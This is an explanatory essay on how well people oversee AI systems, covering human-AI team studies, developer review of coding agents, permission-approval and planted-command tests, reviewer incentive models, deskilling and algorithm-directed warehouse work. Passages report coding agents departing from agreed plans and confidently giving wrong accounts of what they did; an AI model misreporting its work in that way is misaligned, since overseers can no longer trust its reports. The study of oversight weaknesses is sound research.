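Earlier experiments suggested that a human with the final say can make a good system worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems.

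Combinations of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large improvement. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On average, an organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done best by using just the stronger of the two.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. When classifying bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people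 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

These experiments are history in one important sense, since the AI systems in them date from 2023 or earlier. Models have since improved enormously, which puts more tasks in the group where a person lowers the score. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their fact-checkers would fare with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, when it could search the web:

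| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 86.4% |
| People, after seeing its estimate for every statement | 83.0% |
| People for the 13.9% of statements where it is least sure, Sol for the rest | 86.7% |

The figures involving people are projections that assume people would respond to a given probability from Sol just as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. Sol may also be better than its score indicates. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

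*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception in conversations. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing between the human and AI answers according to how confident each was raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

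They also took the questions on which the AI was least sure and showed participants its two likeliest answers, with reasons. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had answered incorrectly. So the assistance mostly helped people accept correct answers rather than catch the AI's mistakes, which is what an overseer has to do. Most participants were presumably not specialists in the subjects of these hard science questions, and a chemist checking chemistry answers might well do better.

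A more hopeful paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), went back to the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro analysis to check whether participants had ever had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable, and found that they mostly hadn't. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them which answers had been right.

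Ten of the papers did include such feedback. With it, the human-AI combination outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations. Without it, the combination did worse by 0.17, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with the combination 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. This makes sense, because a fluent explanation of a wrong answer is persuasive until people learn the answer was wrong.

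Berger and colleagues describe this only as a correlation because none of the studies assigned feedback at random. The fact-checking experiment is another reason for caution, since its participants saw the right answer after every statement and still overruled a confident AI too often.

### Developers and their agents

In most of these experiments, people judge one answer at a time. But an AI agent may take dozens of steps and return hundreds of lines of code, and the person in charge has to decide which parts to look at. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they make that choice. Twelve used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews describe well-equipped enthusiasts more than typical users.

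These developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They gave it standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, argued with it over a plan and divided the work into small pieces. Hardly any watched it run. Those who noticed a problem during a run usually did so from an indirect sign, such as a task taking suspiciously long. One developer found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it.

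Most of the remaining checking came at the end, and how thorough it was depended on what the code was for. One developer who contributed to a large shared system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was hard because the developers understood the agent's code less well than their own. Each fix the agent made might also have changed something else, so they had to read everything again.

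The interviewees took shortcuts to cope. Several read the agent's plan closely and then assumed that the agent had followed it. One developer objected to anything wrong in the plan but ignored what happened between the plan and the finished work. This approach misses every departure from the plan, and other interviewees had seen many. In one case, an agent forgot an important technical decision within hours and made a different one. One developer estimated that about 10% of the time, an agent confidently gave a wrong explanation for what it had done.

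Others relied on tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Test results are much quicker to read than code, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose an agent writes the refund function for an online shop, and the tests check only a £20 refund on a £50 order. Every test passes, even though the function would also refund £80 on that order. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have built the same misunderstanding into the tests and the code. One interviewee thought people could stop reading the code altogether, as long as humans reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. Reviewers would still have to notice that the tests lack the £80 case, though that may be easier than finding the error in the code.

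Developers also skimmed summaries and lists of changes, which can reveal a missing file but probably not a subtle error. They trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer had the authority to reject the code and took the time to read it, but didn't know enough to judge it. Another asked two agents the same question and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

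Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, which seems fair. But the interviews can't show how many errors got through, because the researchers didn't inspect the code the developers had approved.

### How often users say yes

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has figures that cover many more people. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it takes certain actions, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of them may only have changed their minds about what they wanted, but the higher rejection rate for plans fits the interviews, in which developers focused on the plan.

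Many users avoid some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request.

Anthropic tested whether people were reading the requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the requests blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped six that the check would have let through, so using both would have caught 943.

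Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers looking bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. A developer protecting her company's database would presumably refuse more often than 13.6% of the time. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had equally little to lose at the start.

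Experienced Claude Code users let it run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News adds that the share passed 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions, and that they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be better oversight, but an interruption can also mean that the user forgot to mention something, and the counts don't separate those interruptions from ones that catch mistakes.

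### Short tests of long jobs

The teachers spent about seven minutes on their survey, and the researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each one completed. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. With that much use, people could learn exactly where an agent tends to go wrong, as Berger and colleagues hope, or they could stop reading, as many of the testers apparently did within one session. None of these experiments followed the same people for months to see which happens.

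Most of these studies also used planted errors or questions with known answers so that researchers could count what people missed. Every teacher saw a wrong mark, and every tester saw one dangerous command that was meant to be obvious. Errors at work may be much rarer and better hidden, so people might catch even fewer.

The lack of consequences probably biases the results the other way. No student received the teachers' marks, and the dangerous commands never ran. Even the fact-checkers, who had money at stake, lost only 35 cents and a slightly better chance of winning a lottery when they were wrong. If Ana overlooks the paint tins on top of the lampshades, she will hear about it from the packing staff before lunch. Such feedback, which most experiments left out, gives her a reason to check tomorrow's plan more carefully.

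*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits when clinicians worked with AI. But those studies usually measured short-term performance on a task, such as reading a scan, and seldom tracked what happened to the patients.

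## Why does checking weaken as AI improves?

Suppose Ana's planning system improves until it produces one bad plan a month instead of one a day. She may decide that ten minutes of checking every morning is no longer worth it because she so rarely finds an error, which is a problem of incentives. She may still open every plan but scroll through it while thinking about something else, which is a problem of attention. Or she may read the bad plan closely and miss the error because she hasn't planned a shift herself for a year and has lost the skill.

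In each case the paint tins end up on top of the lampshades, but the remedies differ. A bonus for finding errors might get Ana to open the plan, but it won't keep her attention on the four-hundredth line or remind her of what she has forgotten.

### What a catch has to be worth

Checking costs the reviewer something, even if only time and tedium. Call that cost *c* for each item. If the AI errs on a share *e* of the items, and an inspection finds an existing error with probability *d*, then she finds an error in a share *e* × *d* of her inspections. If each catch earns her *b*, inspecting pays only when

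*b* ≥ *c* / (*e* × *d*)

Suppose inspecting an item takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and finds 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong on 10% of items, she needs to gain $12.50 from each error she catches for inspection to be worth the effort. If the AI is wrong on 1% of items, she needs $125, and at 0.1% she needs $1,250.

The reward for catching an error can be money, a manager's thanks, or avoiding an angry call from a customer. But a manager rarely becomes ten times more grateful for each catch when errors become ten times rarer. If a catch is always worth $50 to her, inspecting is no longer worth her effort once the error rate drops below 2.5%.

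In this simple version, better AI doesn't raise what the employer pays for review. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer catches one error per 1,250 inspections and earns $1,250 for it, so her expected pay is still $1 per item. But each catch costs more as errors become rarer, and at some point the employer may reasonably stop paying for inspection. If an uncaught error costs the company $500, inspection is worth paying for at an error rate of 1% but not at 0.1%.

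### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School use the term *human-AI contracting paradox* for a situation in which the employer's total cost rises. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating people to inspect the AI's work "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. The extra cost comes from the model's assumptions that the employer can't observe effort, that pay depends only on whether the final answer is right, and that pay can't fall below zero. The employer therefore can't tell a mistake the reviewer fixed from an answer the AI got right by itself, and has to pay for both.

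If an AI errs on 1% of items, a reviewer who submits its answers without checking them is right 99% of the time. Checking raises that to 99.8%. If checking an item takes $1 worth of effort, she must be paid $125 per right answer for the extra 0.8 percentage points to be worth it, and she would receive that payment on almost every item.

| AI's error rate | Smallest reward that makes inspecting pay | Expected pay per item if she earns it only for catches | Expected pay per item if she earns it for every right answer |
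|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $1 | $12.25 |
| 1% | $125 | $1 | $124.75 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1 | $1,249.75 |

Fines would solve the problem in theory, but the rule that pay can't fall below zero excludes them. Without that rule, the employer could pay a flat $1.25 per item and take back $125 for every wrong answer. A reviewer who inspected everything would lose an average of 25 cents per item to fines, leaving the $1 that covers her effort. But she could also owe $125 for an item that paid her $1.25, and few people would accept those terms.

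Yin and colleagues conclude that the cost still rises under more elaborate pay rules, as long as those rules depend only on accuracy. But the choice of rule greatly affects how much the employer pays. If the employer pays only for flawless batches of 100 items, the expected cost is about $1.81 per item when 1% of items contain errors and $13 when 0.1% do. Larger batches would lower the cost further, but a single missed error would then cost the reviewer a larger share of her income.

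An employer can avoid much of this by keeping the AI's original answers and comparing them with the final ones to see what the reviewer corrected. The employer can then pay only for the errors the reviewer catches, at a cost of about $1 per item. Yin and colleagues instead propose planting errors and paying reviewers to find those. The paradox is therefore most severe when the company sees only the finished work or can't tell which corrections were right.

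Companies that do face this problem have some unattractive choices. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists delaying adoption, letting the AI work alone and accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Reviewers might earn more as AI improves. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that when better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, it raises the worker's rents, meaning pay beyond what it would take to keep her in the job. But a reviewer on a fixed salary with no reward for catching errors seems more likely to check less than to earn more.

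### Recruiters and the better algorithm

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check a better AI less. He started from a model in which a recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can either accept it or spend effort to find out the truth. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if she is less than 90% sure. If the AI leaves her 80% sure, she investigates and gets every candidate right. With a better AI that leaves her 92% sure, she accepts its assessment and gets 8% of candidates wrong. With a perfect AI she is always right again, so her accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

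For simplicity, Dell'Acqua assumed in the model that investigating always reveals the truth, but this didn't hold for the people he later studied.

He hired 181 professional recruiters at their own hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, and asked each to judge 44 résumés for a job that needed strong maths. He had built the résumés from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew each candidate's maths ability. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. The first 12 résumés were practice, eight of them with the AI, and recruiters learned after each one whether they had been correct. The main results cover the other 32 résumés and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

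Without AI, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time. The better of the two imperfect AIs added 2.1 percentage points, and the worse one added 3.1. The experiment became famous for this ordering, but if the two AIs were equally helpful, a gap this large between them would still turn up by chance about half the time. Dell'Acqua also scored the decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence, and on that scale the worse AI's advantage was about 0.2 points, at the edge of statistical significance.

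The difference in time was much clearer. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds per résumé without AI, 30 with the worse AI and 19 with the better one. They followed the worse AI's advice 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the better one. The worse AI made recruiters slow down, while those with the better AI spent about as long as those with none, even though the paper's title suggests that good AI puts people to sleep. Recruiters with the worse AI hardly opened more sections of the résumés, so it isn't obvious what they did with the extra ten seconds.

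Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, objects that the groups differed in more than the quality of their AI. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well", with "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well", with "some" mistakes. They also included each AI's accuracy rate. Collins suspects that the words may have mattered more than the numbers, and that a modest description of the better AI might have kept people just as alert. He doubts that a repeat experiment would find the difference in accuracy, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

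The practice round supports his objection. Over eight résumés, the better AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the worse AI would make 2. Hardly anyone could tell them apart on that evidence, so recruiters must have relied largely on what they read in the instructions.

This doesn't resolve the doubts about the accuracy result, but it fits the incentive argument, because a reviewer decides whether to check based on what she believes the error rate is. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of items and her employer offers the right bonus for that rate, $125 per error caught. If she thinks the error rate is 0.1%, she expects to earn only 10 cents per inspection, so she doesn't inspect. The Greek teachers also responded to a label when they corrected less of a harsh mark that they thought an AI had given.

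Agarwal and colleagues' study of fact-checkers is probably better evidence that confidence in an AI reduces effort. The same people saw both confident and unsure predictions, and they spent less time on statements with confident ones. However, some of those statements may have been easier to check.

### Attention runs out

A bonus of $1,250 gives a reviewer a strong reason to inspect, but she still has to stay alert through about 1,250 items for each error she finds. Failing to stay alert is usually called *complacency*. Parasuraman, who had helped to refine the ten-level automation scale, reviewed the research on complacency with Manzey in 2010. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, summarise the review as evidence that people overuse imperfect automated aids and so make errors of omission and commission. Ana makes an error of omission if she overlooks the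 dark aisle because the system didn't flag it, and an error of commission if she approves the paint tins because the system put them there.

Attention and incentives are hard to separate in practice. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. Tiredness is the natural explanation, but they had also seen dozens of harmless requests and may have concluded that the next one would be harmless too. An experimenter could test whether they were still able to pay attention by offering a large reward for catches late in the session and seeing if refusals recovered fully.

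### Practice disappears

Even people who are keen to check can lose the skill to do it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an *irony of automation*. Machines take over the routine work and leave people the cases that the machines can't handle, which tend to be the hardest. But the routine work kept people in practice, so without it they are less prepared to step in on those hard cases.

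*The Institutional Window* (2026) puts a similar idea into a small model, in which people gain skill by working on cases where the AI fails and lose it when they leave cases to the AI. Suppose people gain as much skill from working on one failure as they lose by leaving ten cases to the AI. If the AI fails on 10% of cases, people have to work through half of all cases to keep their skill constant. If it fails on 1%, they have to work through 91%. At 0.1%, they have to work through 99%, so the AI saves them almost no work.

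These numbers assume that going over a correct answer teaches nothing. In the model, the effect can become very small if correct answers teach something, but it disappears only if they teach exactly as much as failures. If a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure, people need to work through 15% of cases when the AI fails on 10%, and 17% when it fails on 0.1%. The size of the effect therefore depends on how people check. A radiologist who writes down her own reading before she sees the AI's probably learns something from every scan, unlike one who only clicks "approve". The model can't show how fast either would lose her skill.

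### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe how this could happen. A user who has to keep approving an agent's requests stops reading them closely, a habit known as approval fatigue. She also does less of the underlying work, so she gets less practice at weighing evidence and spotting what looks wrong. Eventually she loses *situation awareness*, which means knowing what the system is doing and what state it has left things in. When the agent fails, she has to switch suddenly from skimming to careful analysis, which people find hard in the middle of a task.

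Newcomers may be worse off, because they could spend years approving an agent's work without ever learning to do it themselves.

The strength of the evidence for these steps varies. Experiments have measured automation bias and anchoring. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of sustained AI use, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and the weaker connectivity may only show that people were doing less of the work, rather than losing skill.

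There is less evidence about agents themselves. Most of it comes from interviews, including some in which developers admitted to trusting an agent's plan instead of reading its work, and from complaints by users, one of whom called the loop "stultifying". These accounts show that people take shortcuts and get bored, but not that anyone's ability declined. Showing that would require testing the same overseers before and after months on the job. For now, the argument about situation awareness is an analogy, based mainly on older research into other kinds of automation. It may well hold for coding agents, since they also work for long stretches without needing help.

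Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which is some evidence against a steady decline in checking. However, people who were bad at using it may have given up earlier, which could explain the difference.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that weak oversight could reinforce itself. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, so approvals from people who weren't paying attention could influence how the next model behaves.

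### When less checking still means fewer errors

None of this proves that the final results get worse. If an AI errs on 10% of items and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 200 errors get through in every 10,000 items. If a better AI errs on 1% and nobody checks its work, only 100 get through. In this example, a company that switches to the new AI and stops checking lets fewer errors through as long as the new AI's error rate is below 2%.

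Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like the recruiters' altogether, because recruiters who used the better AI got about 26 résumés in 100 wrong, while the AI alone would have got 15 wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' best policy automates only the cases where the AI is confident and gives the rest to people. This also gives people more incentive to check, because they inspect the items where they are most likely to find an error.

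But a count of errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose a company uses AI to process 10,000 invoices. A minor error costs $10, and a severe one, such as paying a fraudster, costs $10,000. The older AI makes 990 minor errors and ten severe ones. The better AI makes 100 errors, but its severe errors may not have fallen as quickly as its minor ones. Checking an invoice costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, whether minor or severe.

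| Arrangement | Errors that get through | Severe errors among them | Losses plus cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI, everything checked | 200 | 2 | $31,980 |
| Better AI with 1 severe error, nothing checked | 100 | 1 | $10,990 |
| Better AI with 5 severe errors, nothing checked | 100 | 5 | $50,950 |
| Better AI with 5 severe errors, everything checked | 20 | 1 | $20,190 |

If severe errors fall tenfold along with the minor ones, the company is right to stop checking, because inspecting every invoice would cost $10,000 and save less than $9,000. If severe errors only halve, dropping the checks still halves the number of errors that get through, but it raises the total cost by more than half. Checking every invoice would then save about $41,000 for the same $10,000, provided reviewers still caught 80% of errors when errors had become ten times rarer.

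Even an improved AI can let through more errors in total if it is given more work. A company that trusts its AI may increase its workload from 10,000 invoices to 30,000 and stop checking them. At an error rate of 1%, that produces 300 errors, more than got through when the older AI processed 10,000 invoices and the company checked them all.

Qi and Wang reach a related result by modeling workers who divide limited time between doing each project carefully and finishing more projects. When workers judge the AI's ability correctly, better AI always improves the combined result of their projects, even though they spend less effort on each one. When they overrate the AI, they can cut their effort so far that a better AI makes the combined result worse. When they underrate it, the combined result still improves, but more slowly.

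People can misjudge an AI even after using it. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by the research group METR in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but the developers still believed afterwards they had saved time.

The invoice company has a similar difficulty, because it needs to know how many severe errors its AI makes before it can decide whether to stop checking. At five per 10,000 invoices, a reviewer who checks 200 a day will find one about every ten working days, so even a month of careful checking gives only a rough estimate. Once the checks stop, the company learns about a severe error only when somebody notices the missing money.

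## Can people who are directed by AI catch and correct its mistakes?

Workers directed by software can notice problems that it may have no data on. A warehouse picker can see that bleach has leaked over the item she has to fetch, a courier can see that the police have closed the bridge on his route, and a loader can feel that a pallet is about to tip. These workers also have an advantage over the teachers and fact-checkers in experiments on checking AI, because they run into the error while doing their job and don't have to search for it.

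People directed by AI miss other errors. Ben can't tell whether his route is twice as long as it needs to be, but Ana might notice this from the whole plan.

A worker who notices an error can't always correct it. That depends mostly on whether she is allowed to depart from the instruction, has time to explain why, has somewhere to send the explanation, and can do all this without lowering her score.

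### What a report costs

Suppose a picker called Carla has a target of 300 items an hour, and 2% of the instructions she gets are wrong, which makes six an hour. Reporting one takes her a minute, because she has to find the right menu and type an explanation, and in that time she would have picked five items. If she reports all six, she picks 270 items that hour, 10% under target. If she says nothing, she stays on target and nobody finds out that she knew, so staying silent is rational for anyone who needs the job.

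How much honesty costs her depends on how the company designs the report:

| What Carla does about six wrong instructions | Time it takes | Items credited that hour | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types a full report each time | 6 minutes | 270 | What is wrong, and where |
| Presses an accurate button, such as "aisle blocked", at 12 seconds each | 72 seconds | 294 | The type of problem, and where |
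| Presses "missing" when the item isn't missing, at 2 seconds each | 12 seconds | 299 | Something false |
| Types a full report each time, and each report counts as five items | 6 minutes | 300 | What is wrong, and where |

Using the accurate button sets her back by 2% of her target and gives the company most of what it needs. Counting each report as five items removes the penalty, but it could tempt her to invent errors if she can get a minute's credit for a report that takes 20 seconds.

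For the company, even the full report saves more time than it takes. If a shelf has the wrong label and each of the next 40 pickers who go there would waste 30 seconds on it, Carla's one-minute report saves them 20 minutes in total. But spending that minute lowers her own rate, while nearly all of the time saved goes to other people.

She could report all six errors and still reach 300 by picking each other item in 10.8 seconds instead of 12. A picker who is already close to a warning can't work that fast, so the company will hear most from its quickest workers and least from those who struggle with a heavy item on a high shelf. Yet the slower workers may know more about what is wrong with the shelf.

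Amazon workers describe similar pressures. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 people from 16 of the company's American warehouses, and Cheon also spent long periods reading workers' forums. One interviewee said that reaching 99.6% of the rate still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. By that standard, a single full report would make Carla an underperformer, because it would leave her at 98.3%. The same interviewee wanted credit for handling items that can't be fully processed because they are faulty. Another said that when the conveyor stopped, the system recorded more misses against her.

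### Explaining it afterwards

These workers can report a mistake to a manager, but often only after the software has recorded a gap in their work. One interviewee called explaining such a gap "bridging" the dead time, and a manager who accepts the explanation can clear the worker's record. Another said explaining 20 idle minutes had "varying levels of success", because some managers believed the worker and others gave a verbal warning. A third recalled the system logging an hour of work as a break. Management accepted the correction because they got on well with this worker, who thought other people might have had trouble.

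Cheon and Erickson call a manager in this position a "context prober", someone who checks whether an unusually low number has an innocent cause. These checks protect workers from some of the system's errors, but unevenly, because whether an explanation reaches the record can depend on who gives it. They also don't fix the cause of the low number. When a manager accepts that a conveyor jammed, she removes the penalty for the gap, but the conveyor is likely to jam again unless she also tells someone who can repair it.

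Some errors can't be shown by pointing to a single instruction. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that the scheduling system always seemed to put the same colleague at the bar. He guessed it favoured whoever was faster, but he had no way to check. Each assignment looked harmless by itself, and to object to the pattern he would have needed to see several weeks of assignments and the rules behind them. He also said he now had much less contact with managers and other workers, so he had fewer chances to ask.

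Supervisors can have the same problem. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* describes managers who had been bypassing a system that recommends where to put staff. Some said that it overreacted to brief dips in package volume and proposed staffing cuts that made no sense on the floor. In a planning document, Amazon called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". Enforcement would make managers bypass the system less often, including when they are right.

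### When packers choose another box

The company also has a reason to want workers to follow the system. A supply chain analyst complained to Lee and colleagues about workers who ignored the system's output, saying "it breaks everything for everyone else." A worker sees her own task and may not know what depends on it. For example, a picker who skips a slow item because she thinks it can wait could delay a lorry.

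Packers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba received instructions from software on which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment there in which packers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages.

The study distinguishes two kinds of departure from the algorithm's instructions. In an *information deviation*, the packer uses information that the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. For example, she might see that a cushion will squash into a smaller box than its listed dimensions suggest. In a *complexity deviation*, she can't or doesn't want to follow the instruction exactly, perhaps because seven items fit into the box only in one fiddly arrangement, so she takes a bigger box. Overall, the departures made packing slower and less efficient, despite the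 packers' better solutions.

Sun and colleagues built a version of Alibaba's algorithm that predicted which packages workers would probably move to a larger box, and assigned many of those a larger box from the start. Workers could still switch boxes, though Alibaba could have forbidden it. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut average packing time by 4.5%. WashU Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) adds that the savings from shorter delays exceed any extra material cost of the bigger boxes.

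Correcting a system this way takes unusually little effort. Packers didn't have to stop and type a report, because the company's data recorded when they took a different box. Carla has no equivalent, because her scanner doesn't let her do the job any other way.

The method still leaves out the packer's reasons. A packer might switch to a larger box because the small one would crush a lampshade, or just because of tiredness. The two switches look much alike, and a prediction based on past switches would suggest the larger box either way. That may not matter much for boxes, where the worst outcome is wasted cardboard. But a loader who keeps refusing to stack a certain pallet may have noticed a safety problem, and a company that only predicted his refusals and sent those pallets to someone else would make things worse.

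### Replacing the manager who assigns the work

Another experiment at Alibaba seems to suggest that workers do better when software directs them. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 study of 50 warehouse pickers, who usually received lists of about 20 items. Half got each list from a person who appeared to have chosen it. The other half scanned a barcode and received the list on a device. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the second group was 17.9% more productive over two weeks, or 15.6% after the researchers adjusted for differences in the workers, the time of day and the workload.

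The same algorithm produced every list in both groups, including the lists a person handed out, so the experiment tested only the effect of workers' beliefs about where their work came from. Pickers who thought an algorithm had assigned their work considered the process fairer, and those who cared most about fairness sped up the most. This fits a pattern that *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes in the wider research. Studies that find higher productivity under AI management tend to involve workers who value its consistency, particularly if they expect human managers to be biased.

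Bai and colleagues measured speed, so their result provides little evidence about errors. A picker who trusts the list may well work faster partly because she has stopped wondering whether it is right.

Peru's environmental enforcement agency had a backlog of legal cases against companies, and its managers normally decided which analyst handled each one. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly divided the analysts into two groups. An algorithm replaced the managers' choices for 56 analysts, while managers still assigned cases to the other 39. The algorithm first allocated cases to all the analysts. The agency then deleted the lists for the managers' group and asked the managers to distribute those cases themselves, so both methods drew on the same pool. The final data cover 1,405 cases.

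Analysts whose managers assigned their cases finished about 40% of them by the end of 2023. The share was about five percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned the cases. The evidence for a real difference is moderate, since a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time if the assignment method had no effect. The cases the algorithm assigned didn't lead to different fines or to more successful appeals, so the analysts weren't working more slowly in exchange for better quality.

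Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the drop to the loss of managers' knowledge about their analysts. Managers sent complex cases to experienced analysts, and they knew who wrote well and who stayed calm near a deadline. None of that was in the agency's data. When the agency ran the algorithm in June, it hadn't yet hired 34 of the 104 analysts who were due to receive cases. The managers may also have had an easier job than usual, because the experiment left them with fewer analysts to consider.

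At the same time, the agency tried a milder use of software, showing analysts suggested completion dates for some of their cases. This raised on-time completion by about four points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned. Analysts could ignore the dates if a case turned out harder than it looked.

None of these experiments directly compares the human-directed and AI-directed arrangements. At Alibaba and in Peru, people in both groups carried out work assigned to them, and the researchers varied who assigned it or appeared to. A direct test would randomly put people in Ana's position or Ben's for the same job, with the same errors planted in the plan. Researchers could then count separately how many errors people noticed and how many they corrected. Ben's group might well notice more errors but correct fewer, since they would encounter problems during the work that Ana's group had overlooked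 on paper, but could do much less about them.

### Tricks, and what they do to the data

Workers who can't correct a system openly often find ways around it. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees called these "tricks", and most of the tricks protect the worker's rate:

- *Cherry-picking.* A picker who gets a badly spread-out route logs out of the scanner and waits about five minutes, until the system gives the route to somebody else. Then she logs back in and will probably get a better one.
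- *Virtual picking.* A picker with a printer on her cart prints the barcodes for several shelves and items, then scans them all while standing in one place.
- *Batch scanning.* A worker storing ten copies of a book scans the book and the shelf ten times in a row, then puts all ten away in one pile.
- *Covering for a friend.* A worker leaves for the toilet, and after two or three minutes a neighbour scans an item at the empty station so that no idle time appears.

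Each trick makes a record less accurate, and managers use those records to find problems. One interviewee explained that the logs can show when people picking from a certain aisle are 10% slower than elsewhere. Suppose a normal pick takes 30 seconds, and one in a badly laid-out aisle takes 33. If pickers scan a fifth of that aisle's items from printed barcodes, at five seconds each, its recorded average falls to 27.4 seconds. The aisle now looks faster than the others, so managers won't see a reason to rearrange it.

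Batch scanning can cause trouble for the next person. The worker who described it said it works as long as you have counted correctly. If he scans ten books but shelves only nine, the inventory shows a book that isn't there, and a later picker will spend part of her 12 seconds looking for it. Cherry-picking leaves the slow route to a colleague, who then looks slow on the record.

According to one interviewee, some managers alter the records too, editing workers' logged activities to hide hours that would make their own team's throughput look bad. Anyone at head office who compares warehouses is then using numbers that both workers and managers have had reason to adjust.

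Some of these tricks are probably improvements. Shelving ten identical books together is quicker than shelving them one at a time, and the picker who printed barcodes said it saved her from repeating the same trip just to follow the computer's instructions. In Sun and colleagues' terms, these could be information deviations. But a picker who has found a better way to work has good reason to hide it from the company, which might ban it or raise the target once everyone uses it.

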